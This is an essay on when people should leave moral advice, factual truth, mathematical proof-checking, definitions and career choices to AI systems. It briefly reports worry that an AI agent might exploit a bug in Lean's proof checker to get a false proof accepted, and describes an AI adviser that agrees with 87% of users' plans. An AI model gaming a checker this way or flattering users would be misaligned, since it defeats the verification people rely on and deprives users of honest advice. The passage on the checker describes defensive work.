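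Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that deferring can be a duty. Other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, and sometimes that means following someone who judges better. Suppose that in cases like this the nurse would be right 70 times in 100 and her adviser 90 times. By deciding alone, she triples the risk of wronging her friend or the patients, and they would bear the harm for the sake of her moral development. Enoch attributes the remaining unease about deference to the emotions that moral judgements normally involve. People want the nurse to be moved by the danger to the patients themselves, and not just by the thought that something is wrong.

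His argument only works if she has good grounds to think the adviser is more reliable. High ratings from readers don't establish this, and an adviser that tends to agree with her gives her very little information. Suppose half of the people who ask about reporting a colleague have the right plan, and the AI system affirms 87% of all plans, as in the donation experiment. Even if it affirms every right plan, it must also affirm 74% of the wrong ones. Its agreement would therefore raise the probability that the nurse is right from 50% to at most 57%. She would learn more by describing the case without revealing which way she leans.

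Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* takes a position between Hills and Enoch, arguing that it is generally worse to keep a moral belief by deference than to form it that way. A person can go on believing for 20 years, on someone else's word, that arctic foxes live in a certain place. But it is disappointing if, after 20 years, being told so is still their only reason for believing that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong. Deference therefore suits urgent cases, and people should think the matter through afterwards if they can.

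If the nurse's colleague is due to prepare chemotherapy doses tonight and she has good reason to trust the advice, she should follow it and speak to the manager now. If he is on leave for a fortnight, she has time to think. Either way, he may one day ask why she reported him, and by then she should have an answer of her own.

### Whether people weigh the advice

Experiments suggest that people often accept AI moral advice without weighing its reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification (2025)* used a version of the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced people's answers about as much without an argument as with one.

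Landes and colleagues found something similar with ordinary dilemmas like the laptop sale. In their first study, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. The advice was equally persuasive under both labels, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. In the second study, 490 people first tried out an AI adviser that was either helpful or absurd. The absurd version answered a question about lazy teammates by recommending daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. When it gave sensible advice about the test dilemma, people changed their answers as much as those who had used the helpful version.

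In the third study, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while obviously bad reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one response at a time, accepting whatever seems good enough. Another possible explanation is that people who read a bare recommendation think of the reasons themselves. Either way, a system can't ensure that people weigh its advice just by attaching an explanation.

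AI advisers may influence what people say without influencing what they do. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI advisers much more rational and trustworthy than the human ones. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. An adviser that mostly agrees with people may have little effect on their choices. In the laptop dilemma, by contrast, the researchers had told the model which side to support.

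### Help that leaves discernment intact

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, distinguish between learning from an authority and learning by inspiration. Someone can learn that it is raining because a friend tells her, or because he points at the window and she looks. Once she has looked, it doesn't matter whether he is reliable or even sincere. If an AI system asks the nurse whether she would report a colleague she disliked, and she realises that she would, the insight is hers whether or not the system has a conscience. The paper therefore favours "Socratic" advisers, which question people instead of telling them what to do.

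Ignatius similarly told those who guide others through his *Exercises* to explain each point briefly, because people gain more from what they find for themselves, and not to push anyone towards one option. An AI system could follow both rules. Like a human guide, it can't feel the nurse's consolation or desolation and has to rely on what she reports. It could keep her diary and point out that she decided to stay silent on the worst night of the month. But a reassuring conversation can itself be mistaken for consolation, so she should see how she feels about it the next day.

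Like a shortlist, a list of considerations can lead the nurse to overlook whatever it omits, even though it seems the most neutral kind of help. If the system mentions loyalty, policy and patient safety, she may never consider that another nurse could get the blame for the missing checks. She can reduce this risk by writing her own list first. Objections work best once she has a provisional view, because they test her reasons without supplying a verdict. Asking for them also counteracts the system's tendency to agree. Questions leave the most for her to decide, unless they imply an answer, as "Could you live with yourself if a patient died?" does.

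Help of this kind can still make someone look more discerning than she is. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier for AI to let people act as if they had some special intelligence than to truly enhance them. Iannuccilli designed a simulated hospital system to catch this by asking users, before they confirm a decision, whether they acted as moral agents or followed the AI's recommendation. But someone who deferred to the AI may sincerely answer that she thought for herself.

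Hills's list of abilities suggests a better test, which is to change the details of the case. Suppose the colleague had missed one check by accident and told the manager himself that evening. If the nurse can say whether she would still report him, and why, she has understood something about the actual case. If she has to ask the AI system again, she was probably deferring to it the first time.

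## Deciding what is true

Whether the nurse's colleague skipped the drug checks is a question of fact. She could compare his signatures with the times he opened the drug cupboard, and an AI system could do it faster. Few people would mind this, though many would object to machines "defining truth". That phrase can mean four things, and people can leave one of them to a machine and keep the others.

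Suppose Ruiz appears to have won a mayoral election by 12 votes. A philosopher could ask what it means for the claim "Ruiz won" to be true. The losing candidate could ask whether one count is enough evidence when the margin is so small. Lawyers could argue over whether a ballot with a tick outside the box is valid, which is a dispute about how to define a category. Somebody also needs the authority to settle the result so that the mayor can take office on time. A machine that recounts the ballots provides evidence, but it doesn't decide which ballots are valid or declare anyone elected.

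### What makes a claim true

On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if the world is the way the claim describes it. The claim that Ruiz won is true if more valid ballots have a mark beside her name than beside anyone else's. Pragmatists explain truth through inquiry and experience. For Charles Sanders Peirce, the truth is the opinion that everyone who investigated a question for long enough would eventually share. For William James, true beliefs are the ones that keep working when people act on them.

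Under both theories, no one can make a factual claim true by saying so. An election officer's announcement doesn't change the marks on the ballots, and Peirce would call the announcement false if further investigation would overturn it. For James, too, a belief needs more than convenience to be true, because a driver who finds it convenient to believe that his tank is full will still run out of petrol if it isn't.

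People can make some things true by declaring them. The officer's declaration makes Ruiz the mayor, and a legislature can make 5 October the voter registration deadline. But declaring Ruiz mayor doesn't change how many people voted for her. An argument that humans should decide what is true therefore has to be about evidence, categories or authority.

### Proofs checked by machine

The best case for letting machines settle questions of evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.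 Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Lean's kernel, a small program, uses basic axioms of logic to check that a proof has no gaps. It applies the same test whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author.

Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any way of setting *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Leaving out smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm needs at most

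2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* divided by √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. That bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who quotes the paper's sharper bound is relying on an argument outside the Lean proof. Lean certifies only the statement in the file, so someone has to check that it is the statement people care about.

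Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a Lean file mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number. The conjecture would then be easy to prove, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but nobody would have learned anything about primes.

This mattered in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several checkers went through the steps.

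Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has had bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding them this year. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

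Human experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* points out that the statement fits on one line and that Alpöge didn't write it. People therefore had to be sure of only that line and the definitions behind it, and could leave the other 17 million lines to the checkers.

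Human referees have sometimes been less certain. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years checking a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Competence is no longer a reason for people to keep the work of checking the steps of a formal proof.

### What the checker leaves to people

A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the documentation published with the proof leaves a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. An AI could help by translating the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics and looking for differences. But the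 translation has to match what Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis meant in 2009, and they are well placed to notice if it doesn't.

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from a correct theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that far outperform ordinary ones. No checker had reviewed that post, and the proof rules out only one kind of advantage, which most experts already thought didn't exist.

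Lean also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. AI systems may become good at predicting which theorems mathematicians will find useful, but those would still be predictions about what people want to understand.

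Understanding a proof takes more than checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student. When he started to present it to his adviser, the adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow "had nothing". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years on Alpöge's proof before they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

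The authority to declare a problem solved is also separate. The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has to decide when to pay. On 22 November it still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

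Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the exponential time hypothesis, makes a similar distinction in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026): "A company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment." He and two colleagues agreed to lead a review of OpenAI's proof. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. The day before, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies stop choosing reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers earlier access than others. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the steps of the proof, because Lean checks them, but OpenAI still chooses which results to publish and who sees them first.

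### Chatbots and voting rules

A proof checker cannot reject a chatbot's wrong answer about how to vote. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, has been asking seven AI products voters' questions: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's two AI search features. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, just before the US midterm elections, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

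Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. In one case, Claude told a voter in Michigan's 4th congressional district that the deadlines for registering online and by mail were later than they were.

Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers ran part of the test through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. OpenAI had meanwhile connected ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information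 and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This seems the most promising remedy, because the answers can then draw on information from the people who administer the rules.

The test doesn't show whether voters would have done better without a chatbot. A neighbour may misremember the deadline too, and a voter searching a county website may give up. To find out, the nonprofit would have needed to have people answer the same questions using their usual sources.

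How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten is good enough for choosing a film, but if it gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, she may be unable to vote. She could check the date on an official website in a minute, but she has no reason to if the chatbot's answer sounds confident.

In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, recommends asking several models and comparing their answers. If one model is wrong a third of the time and another a tenth, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about one question in 30. When they disagree, the voter knows to look further. But their mistakes may not be independent, since both models may rely on the same outdated page. NPR reports that political campaigns now write material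 for chatbots to repeat, which could lead several models to the same false claim.

### Definitions that decide who gets help

A chatbot can also take a side without getting any fact wrong. A Marketplace reporter asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot, and Claude summed it up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. Both descriptions could be accurate, so choosing between them means deciding what matters most about the measure.

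The words "unemployed", "dead" and "poverty" raise the same difficulty as "suspicious", because they describe something and also suggest what people should think or do about it. Governments base decisions on these words.

Suppose a town council has £300,000 to share equally among households in poverty. The town has 1,000 households, all couples. The council could count a household as poor if its income is below 60% of the median, the income of the household in the middle. The median is £30,000, so the poverty line is £18,000. Or the council could apply the same test to income after housing costs. The median is then £24,000, and the line is £14,400.

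| | Retired couple who own their home | Working couple who rent |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £16,000 | £22,000 |
| Housing costs | £1,000 | £11,000 |
| Left after housing | £15,000 | £11,000 |
| Poor before housing costs? | Yes | No |
| Poor after housing costs? | No | Yes |

If 100 of 1,000 households are like the retired couple, 150 are like the renters and the rest are above both lines, the poverty rate depends on how income is counted. Before housing costs, the rate is 10%, and each retired couple gets £3,000 while the renters get nothing. After housing costs, it is 15%, and each renting couple gets £2,000 while the retired couples get nothing. Incomes are the same in both cases, and the two sides can agree on every figure in the table.

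An AI system could apply either definition perfectly. It could also help the council choose between them, for example by finding which one better identifies homes where people skip meals. That evidence would matter if the council wanted to prevent hunger, but not if it wanted to thank people who had worked all their lives. The council has to choose which aim to pursue because the residents elected it to spend their money.

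The danger is that an AI system chooses a definition and nobody notices. If an official asks how many households are in poverty and gets the answer "100", the system has used the definition that leaves out the renters. An AI draft can also shift its readers' opinions, so the official would do better to ask for the figure under each definition, and for examples of households that would gain or lose from a change.

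Official statistics usually count people as unemployed only if they have no job, have recently looked for one and are available to work. Someone who gives up looking after forty rejections is no longer counted. If a government used the unemployment figure to decide where to open job centres, a town where many people had stopped looking could appear to need less help.

Definitions of death can have even more serious consequences. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after tests showed that her brain had stopped functioning. A ventilator kept her heart beating, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law doesn't allow doctors to declare death based on brain function if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She remained on life support there until June 2018, and the two states issued death certificates four and a half years apart.

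Software could help doctors work out whether any part of a patient's brain still functions. If none does but the heart is still beating, software could not determine from a scan whether the patient should count as dead. That depends partly on what people would then be allowed to do, such as stop treatment or remove organs, and on how far the law should respect a family's beliefs.

### The argument for plural, human truth

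Pope Leo XIV discusses the control of public information in paragraphs 132 to 137 of the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026). He calls truth a common good, which belongs to everybody, not just to people with power. He writes that truthful information "does not arise from centralized or automated control". In his view, people reach it by verifying claims, cross-checking sources and arguing responsibly, and they also need to trust one another.

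He fears that whoever controls the main platforms can influence what very many people believe about the world, the family and God. He thinks democracy weakens when people stop caring what is true and settle for what seems useful. He wants rules that make it clearer how online content is selected, and he also wants serious journalism, forums for debate, and schools and universities that teach people to check facts.

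Leo's argument is about how a society finds out what is true. He holds that some truths come before us and bind our conscience. He criticises the belief that humans construct reality, and doesn't think people create truth by agreeing on it.

Philosophers of social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, have a secular version. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that science becomes objective through criticism between people with different background assumptions, since people rarely notice their own. This requires places to publish criticism, some shared standards, a willingness to change in response, and enough equality that nobody's view prevails just because they are powerful. If everyone took their facts from a single AI system, its assumptions would be hard to notice, because people would have no other view to compare them with.

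Suppose five newspapers each check a claim, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of the five are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

Now all five newspapers switch to the same AI system, which is right 90% of the time and gives them all the same answer. Each newspaper is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time instead of 94%. The newspapers also never disagree, so readers can no longer use disagreement as a sign that a claim is doubtful.

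This supports having several sources, but it doesn't require any of them to be human. If the newspapers used five different AI systems that were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Real systems learn from much of the same text, so the true figure would be lower. A government ministry could also control public information without using any AI.

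The case for keeping people involved needs a different basis, and Leo's emphasis on trust and shared practices is a better starting point. Citizens have to live under the definition of poverty and suffer the consequences if officials act on too little evidence. They need to be able to challenge the definition and the standard of evidence, and to get an answer from somebody who can change them. This gives citizens a lasting reason to settle both themselves. It is a much weaker reason to count ballots by hand if a machine counts them better.

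### Human errors and wider access

Human institutions also get facts wrong, and sometimes hide them. Leo concedes this in paragraph 138, where he writes of the shame of seeing painful truths emerge about members of the Church. He thanks the journalists who brought abuses to light. This shows what plurality can achieve, since outsiders exposed what the institution had failed to disclose. AI could help such outsiders. Two reporters at a local paper can't read 40,000 pages of court records, but they could use an AI system to find relevant passages, then check those passages themselves.

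AI can also bring evidence to people who would never have looked for it. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a tool that explains ballot measures without favouring a side. Users can also have it argue against their position or ask them what would change their mind. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that such exchanges could help people question their views and discuss ballot measures with their neighbours. In mathematics, Fortnow points out that a reader stuck in a proof can now ask an AI system for help.

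This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to keep AI away from public facts, but a weaker one to Leo, who says people should neither demonise nor idolise these tools. A voter who uses CivicChats to find arguments she hadn't considered is taking part in the shared search he describes. But if millions of voters relied on it alone, the people who decide which arguments it presents would have the kind of influence he fears.

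A machine can sometimes make the final decision. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system, whose calls normally stand. Everyone already agreed on what "out" meant, and cameras can follow a fast ball better than a person can. But during one match that year, the system failed to call a ball that was clearly out because an operator had switched part of it off by mistake. The umpire had the players replay the point.

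The town could let a machine count the votes for mayor on similar terms. But Ruiz's opponent has to accept losing by 12 votes, and she has more reason to accept the result if her own observers can count the ballots by hand.

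## Choosing a personal vocation

Nobody can rerun a choice of career to see whether it was right. Suppose Nadia, who is 21, has places at a dental school and a conservatoire, where she would train as a pianist. If she becomes a dentist, she will never find out how her life as a pianist would have gone, and by 40 she may no longer care about what makes her hesitate now. An AI system could compare fees, salaries and working hours for her in a minute, but many people would be uneasy if it also made the choice, even if it chose well.

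### Callings, commitments and jobs

A vocation is the work or way of life that a person believes they are meant to follow. In medieval Europe the word usually meant a call to become a priest, monk or nun. Martin Luther argued in the 1520s that a shoemaker or a mother has a calling too, because God looks after people through the ordinary work of their neighbours. He thought most people should serve God in the position they already held, so his idea of a calling concerns how people work more than how they came to their jobs.

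The Catholic Church teaches that God calls everyone to holiness and calls some people to a particular way of life, such as marriage or the priesthood. A man who feels called to be a priest can be ordained only if a bishop also finds him suitable and calls him.

Ignatius of Loyola's rules for weighing consolation and desolation also apply to choosing a vocation. He describes three situations in which someone can choose a state of life well. God may move her so strongly that she can't doubt the choice. She may see a pattern in her consolations and desolations. Or she may be calm and use her reason, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option for serving God. He suggests that she also imagine advising a stranger in her position and looking back on the choice from her deathbed. An AI system could help with the list, but she can use it as Ignatius intended only if she has already decided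 what her life is for.

In the secular sense, a vocation is a commitment, which may be unpaid, that gives a life its direction, such as restoring a polluted river or bringing up a disabled son. Job matching is different because a matching service takes a person's skills and preferences as they are and looks for a post that fits them. The service may succeed in finding the river restorer a well-paid bank post that fits her skills and preferences, and she may still turn it down to continue restoring the river.

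### A predictor that is right 95% of the time

In *Uncomfortable Decisions* (2022), the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L. A. Paul imagine a "benevolent AI" that chooses between job offers. It works out which jobs have pleased people like the user, picks the one with the highest score and, for a small extra fee, turns down the other offer. Suppose Nadia has a similar AI. For any career she names, it predicts whether she would be satisfied with her life ten years later, and it is right 95% of the time.

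That figure might mean very little. People tend to grow fonder of whatever they have chosen, and Bloom cites an experiment in which this happened even when they didn't know what they were choosing. If 95% of dentists and 95% of pianists end up satisfied, a predictor that always predicts satisfaction is right 95% of the time without helping anyone choose between the two careers. Nadia should ask how often predictions of unhappiness turn out to be right.

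Suppose instead that only half of the people in each career end up satisfied, and that the predictor is right 95% of the time, both for those who will be satisfied and for those who won't. Even a predictor this accurate would give half of the people who asked about two careers the same answer for both, if liking one had no connection with liking the other. The true share would probably be higher, since someone with good health and close friends may be satisfied in either.

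The developers would also be unable to test the predictor on careers that people had not taken up, so they would never learn how a dentist would have felt as a pianist.

Still, if the predictor expects Nadia to be satisfied as a pianist and miserable as a dentist, she would be foolish to ignore it. Her own forecast is unlikely to be right 95% of the time, so any reason for her to keep the choice must be something other than her skill at predicting how it will turn out.

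### Options that are on a par

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices stay hard however much the chooser knows. Suppose Nadia judges that neither accountancy nor music would be the better career for her. If the two were equally good, any small improvement in one should make it the better choice. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) gives the example of an accountancy job that pays an extra $500 a year. The raise makes the job better than it was, but it may still be no better than life as a musician. If so, the two original careers weren't equally good.

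Chang calls such options "on a par". They differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either one. This can happen when two options are very different in kind and roughly similar in overall value, so dentistry wouldn't be on a par with playing to an empty bar for no pay.

When options are on a par, Nadia's existing reasons don't settle the choice, but Chang thinks she can create a new one. If she commits herself to music, she gives herself a further reason to be a pianist, which may make that the career she has most reason to choose. She could also drift, for instance into dentistry because it is safe or would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, though it makes Nadia a different kind of person. Kozlovski writes that in such cases people are authors rather than detectives, because there is no right answer to find.

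Nadia's reason for making the choice herself is a standing one, because it doesn't depend on any weakness in AI. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots can't create reasons by committing themselves. Even if a machine could, the commitment would be the machine's and not hers.

With the predictor, the argument applies to fewer cases. If it predicts that she would be happy in one career and miserable in the other, the two are probably no longer on a par. If it predicts that she would be satisfied in both, they may be on a par, and then she has to commit or drift.

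It is also hard for Nadia to tell whether two careers are on a par or she just doesn't know enough about them. Chang replies that people can be sure enough that neither option is better without knowing everything, just as someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights without going back to check. But in her clearest example, a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, the person can taste both, whereas Nadia has never worked in dentistry. A good predictor might show that many choices feel hard only because people lack information.

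Another difficulty is that Chang's commitments don't bind anyone in the future, so Nadia could withdraw hers the next day. The theory may explain how she can rationally choose music, but a vocation is supposed to last through years when the work goes badly, and she will need reasons to keep renewing her commitment during those years.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes the idea of a career app and proposes building machines that recognise hard choices so that a person can contribute at that point. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices because their designers build them to optimise. Such an agent would rank one option as best for Nadia even when none was.

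### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's argument starts from what Nadia can't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches people something they could only learn by having it and also changes their core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

A career can also change what a person values. Paul imagines someone who could become a dentist or a pianist. She would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, though as a pianist she would call her life far more satisfying. In either career, she would be glad she hadn't chosen the other. If Nadia picks the career with the higher happiness rating, she may replace what she cares about now instead of satisfying it.

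The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would have people give some weight to their past, present and future selves. Here is a simplified version that leaves out the past. Suppose Nadia now rates a life in dentistry at 0 and a life in music at +3. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her present self, so that 1 − *w* goes to the person she would become:

dentistry: 0 × *w* + 4 × (1 − *w*) = 4 − 4*w*

music: 3 × *w* + 2 × (1 − *w*) = 2 + *w*

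The calculation favours dentistry if *w* is below 0.4 and music if it is above. A good predictor could supply the 4 and the 2, provided the dentist and the pianist would use the scale in the same way. It couldn't supply *w*, because no fact about Nadia's future satisfaction determines how much weight her present values should get. Paul objects to the whole calculation because it treats Nadia's future selves as if they were other people.

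Other philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood. Similarly, Nadia could spend a summer at a dental surgery. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends making big choices gradual and reversible where possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. This is sensible advice, and an AI system could help Nadia find the surgery.

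Bloom adds that it isn't unusual for a choice to change the chooser's preferences, since people come to prefer whichever of two identical cookies they picked. But picking a cookie doesn't change what someone wants from the next 40 years. Paul's argument still holds for choices large enough to change the values Nadia would use to judge them, and it gives her a reason to decide for herself which of those values should count.

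### Living on instruction

Many people would object that a life lived on instruction isn't one's own. Bloom and Paul tell a joke about a behavioural economist who is agonising over a job offer. When a friend suggests she use the method she teaches, listing the pros and cons, weighting each one and adding them up, she yells that this decision is serious.

Bloom and Paul distinguish two things Nadia might want. Autonomy means making the decision herself, even on foolish grounds. Authenticity, as they use the word, also requires imagining each life well enough to understand what she is choosing. If an AI system picks her career and accepts the place for her, she has neither. If it gives her the scores and she decides, she has autonomy without authenticity. Bloom expects people to be comfortable with that if they trust the data. Paul doubts it, because she thinks numbers leave out too much of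 what each life would be like.

The objection is too strong if it covers every life that began with an instruction. A nun who has vowed obedience goes where her superior sends her, and Luther's shoemaker may have learned his trade because his father apprenticed him. Both can live wholeheartedly. Someone who chose her own career at 18 to impress her friends may feel at 40 that she has been living for them. Whether a life is someone's own also depends on whether she could have refused it and whether she came to have her own reasons for continuing it.

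Now suppose the predictor's forecast is that Nadia will be satisfied only as a dentist. She knows how accurate it is, decides that satisfaction matters more to her than music, and accepts the place at dental school. She has made a real decision, since she decided how much satisfaction should count and would have ignored the forecast if she had cared more about music.

Nadia can't learn from the forecast whether dentistry is worth doing. Bloom accepts that people also want to be moral and to have a purpose, and he mentions evidence that parents report less pleasure than other people but more meaning. Developers could build a predictor of meaning too, but she would still have to weigh meaning against pleasure. A believer would also want to know what God asks of her, and a priest can be unhappy for years without concluding that he was mistaken about his calling.

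She also has to go on being a dentist. If her only reason for staying in the tenth year is that the software strongly recommended it, she has a well-matched job but not a vocation. That may be all she wants, as plenty of people live well without a vocation. If she has come to care about frightened children who haven't seen a dentist in years, dentistry has become her vocation, and how she first came to it no longer matters much.

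### Patients who can't speak

A different machine might predict Nadia's choice rather than her satisfaction. Even if it gave a 95% probability that she would choose music, it would be odd for the conservatoire to enrol her without asking. Medical ethicists have discussed a similar case, in which nobody can ask the person.

When a patient can't decide about treatment, relatives usually try to decide as she would have. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged people's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model that would predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead training a language model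 on the patient's own data, such as emails, blog posts and medical records.

Earp and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that other researchers have since built a similar prototype with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Relatives are about as accurate. If a later version were right 95% of the time, doctors who relied on relatives alone would go against many more patients' wishes than doctors who used it, either by giving treatment the patients would have refused or by withholding treatment they would have wanted.

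Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the model adds nothing useful. If the patient's emails show what she wanted, her relatives should read the emails, with their dates and context. If the emails don't, the model's answer reflects what people in general would want, but in her voice. Marchegiani would use AI to find the patient's own statements and quote them word for word. Earp and colleagues expect their model to point to such evidence too, for example an old email about a friend's father who couldn't speak after a stroke. The two proposals differ most when no such email exists. A relative who then hears a guess in the patient's own voice could easily trust it too much.

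Funer and Hempeler argue that even an accurate prediction of a patient's choice isn't an act of will. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call an advance directive "performative, not merely evidentiary". An advance directive is a document in which someone sets out her wishes about future treatment. Suppose a patient's directive clearly refuses a ventilator, but a model predicts with 95% confidence that she would now accept one. If the directive were only evidence of what she wants, better evidence could outweigh it, but if she made the decision by signing it, the doctors should follow it.

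*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, connects the disagreement to two ideas of autonomy. In the first, autonomy means that decisions fit the patient's preferences, so an accurate prediction helps. In the second, it means that the patient forms and expresses her own decision. Neither a prediction nor a relative's guess can do that for her, so the second idea gives doctors no reason to prefer the relative.

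Earp and colleagues defend prediction for people who can no longer decide for themselves. Nadia still can, so their argument doesn't support letting a machine choose for her. They also mention a proposal in which the model fills in an advance directive while the person is still well, and she edits and approves it. Signing it could then be her own decision, provided she wouldn't have signed the opposite draft just as readily.

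### Parents, teachers and matchmakers

Few people have ever chosen a vocation without guidance. Parents have steered their children into trades, teachers have told pupils what they were good at, and schools have used aptitude tests for generations. If people could take this guidance and still lead lives of their own, they may be able to do the same with advice from AI.

A vocation that an AI suggests would mostly still be a person's own choice if they were free to refuse it. In many arranged marriages, unlike forced ones, the families make the introduction and the couple are free to refuse, and few of those couples would say that somebody else is living their lives. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. A father's threat to stop paying his daughter's fees unless she studies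 dentistry violates that duty more clearly than an app's recommendation that she study it.

Many people also have nobody good to ask about careers. A pupil whose parents left school at 15, and who shares one careers adviser with 600 others, may never have heard that people earn a living by making artificial limbs. An AI system could tell her this and answer her follow-up questions, and without it she might get no advice at all.

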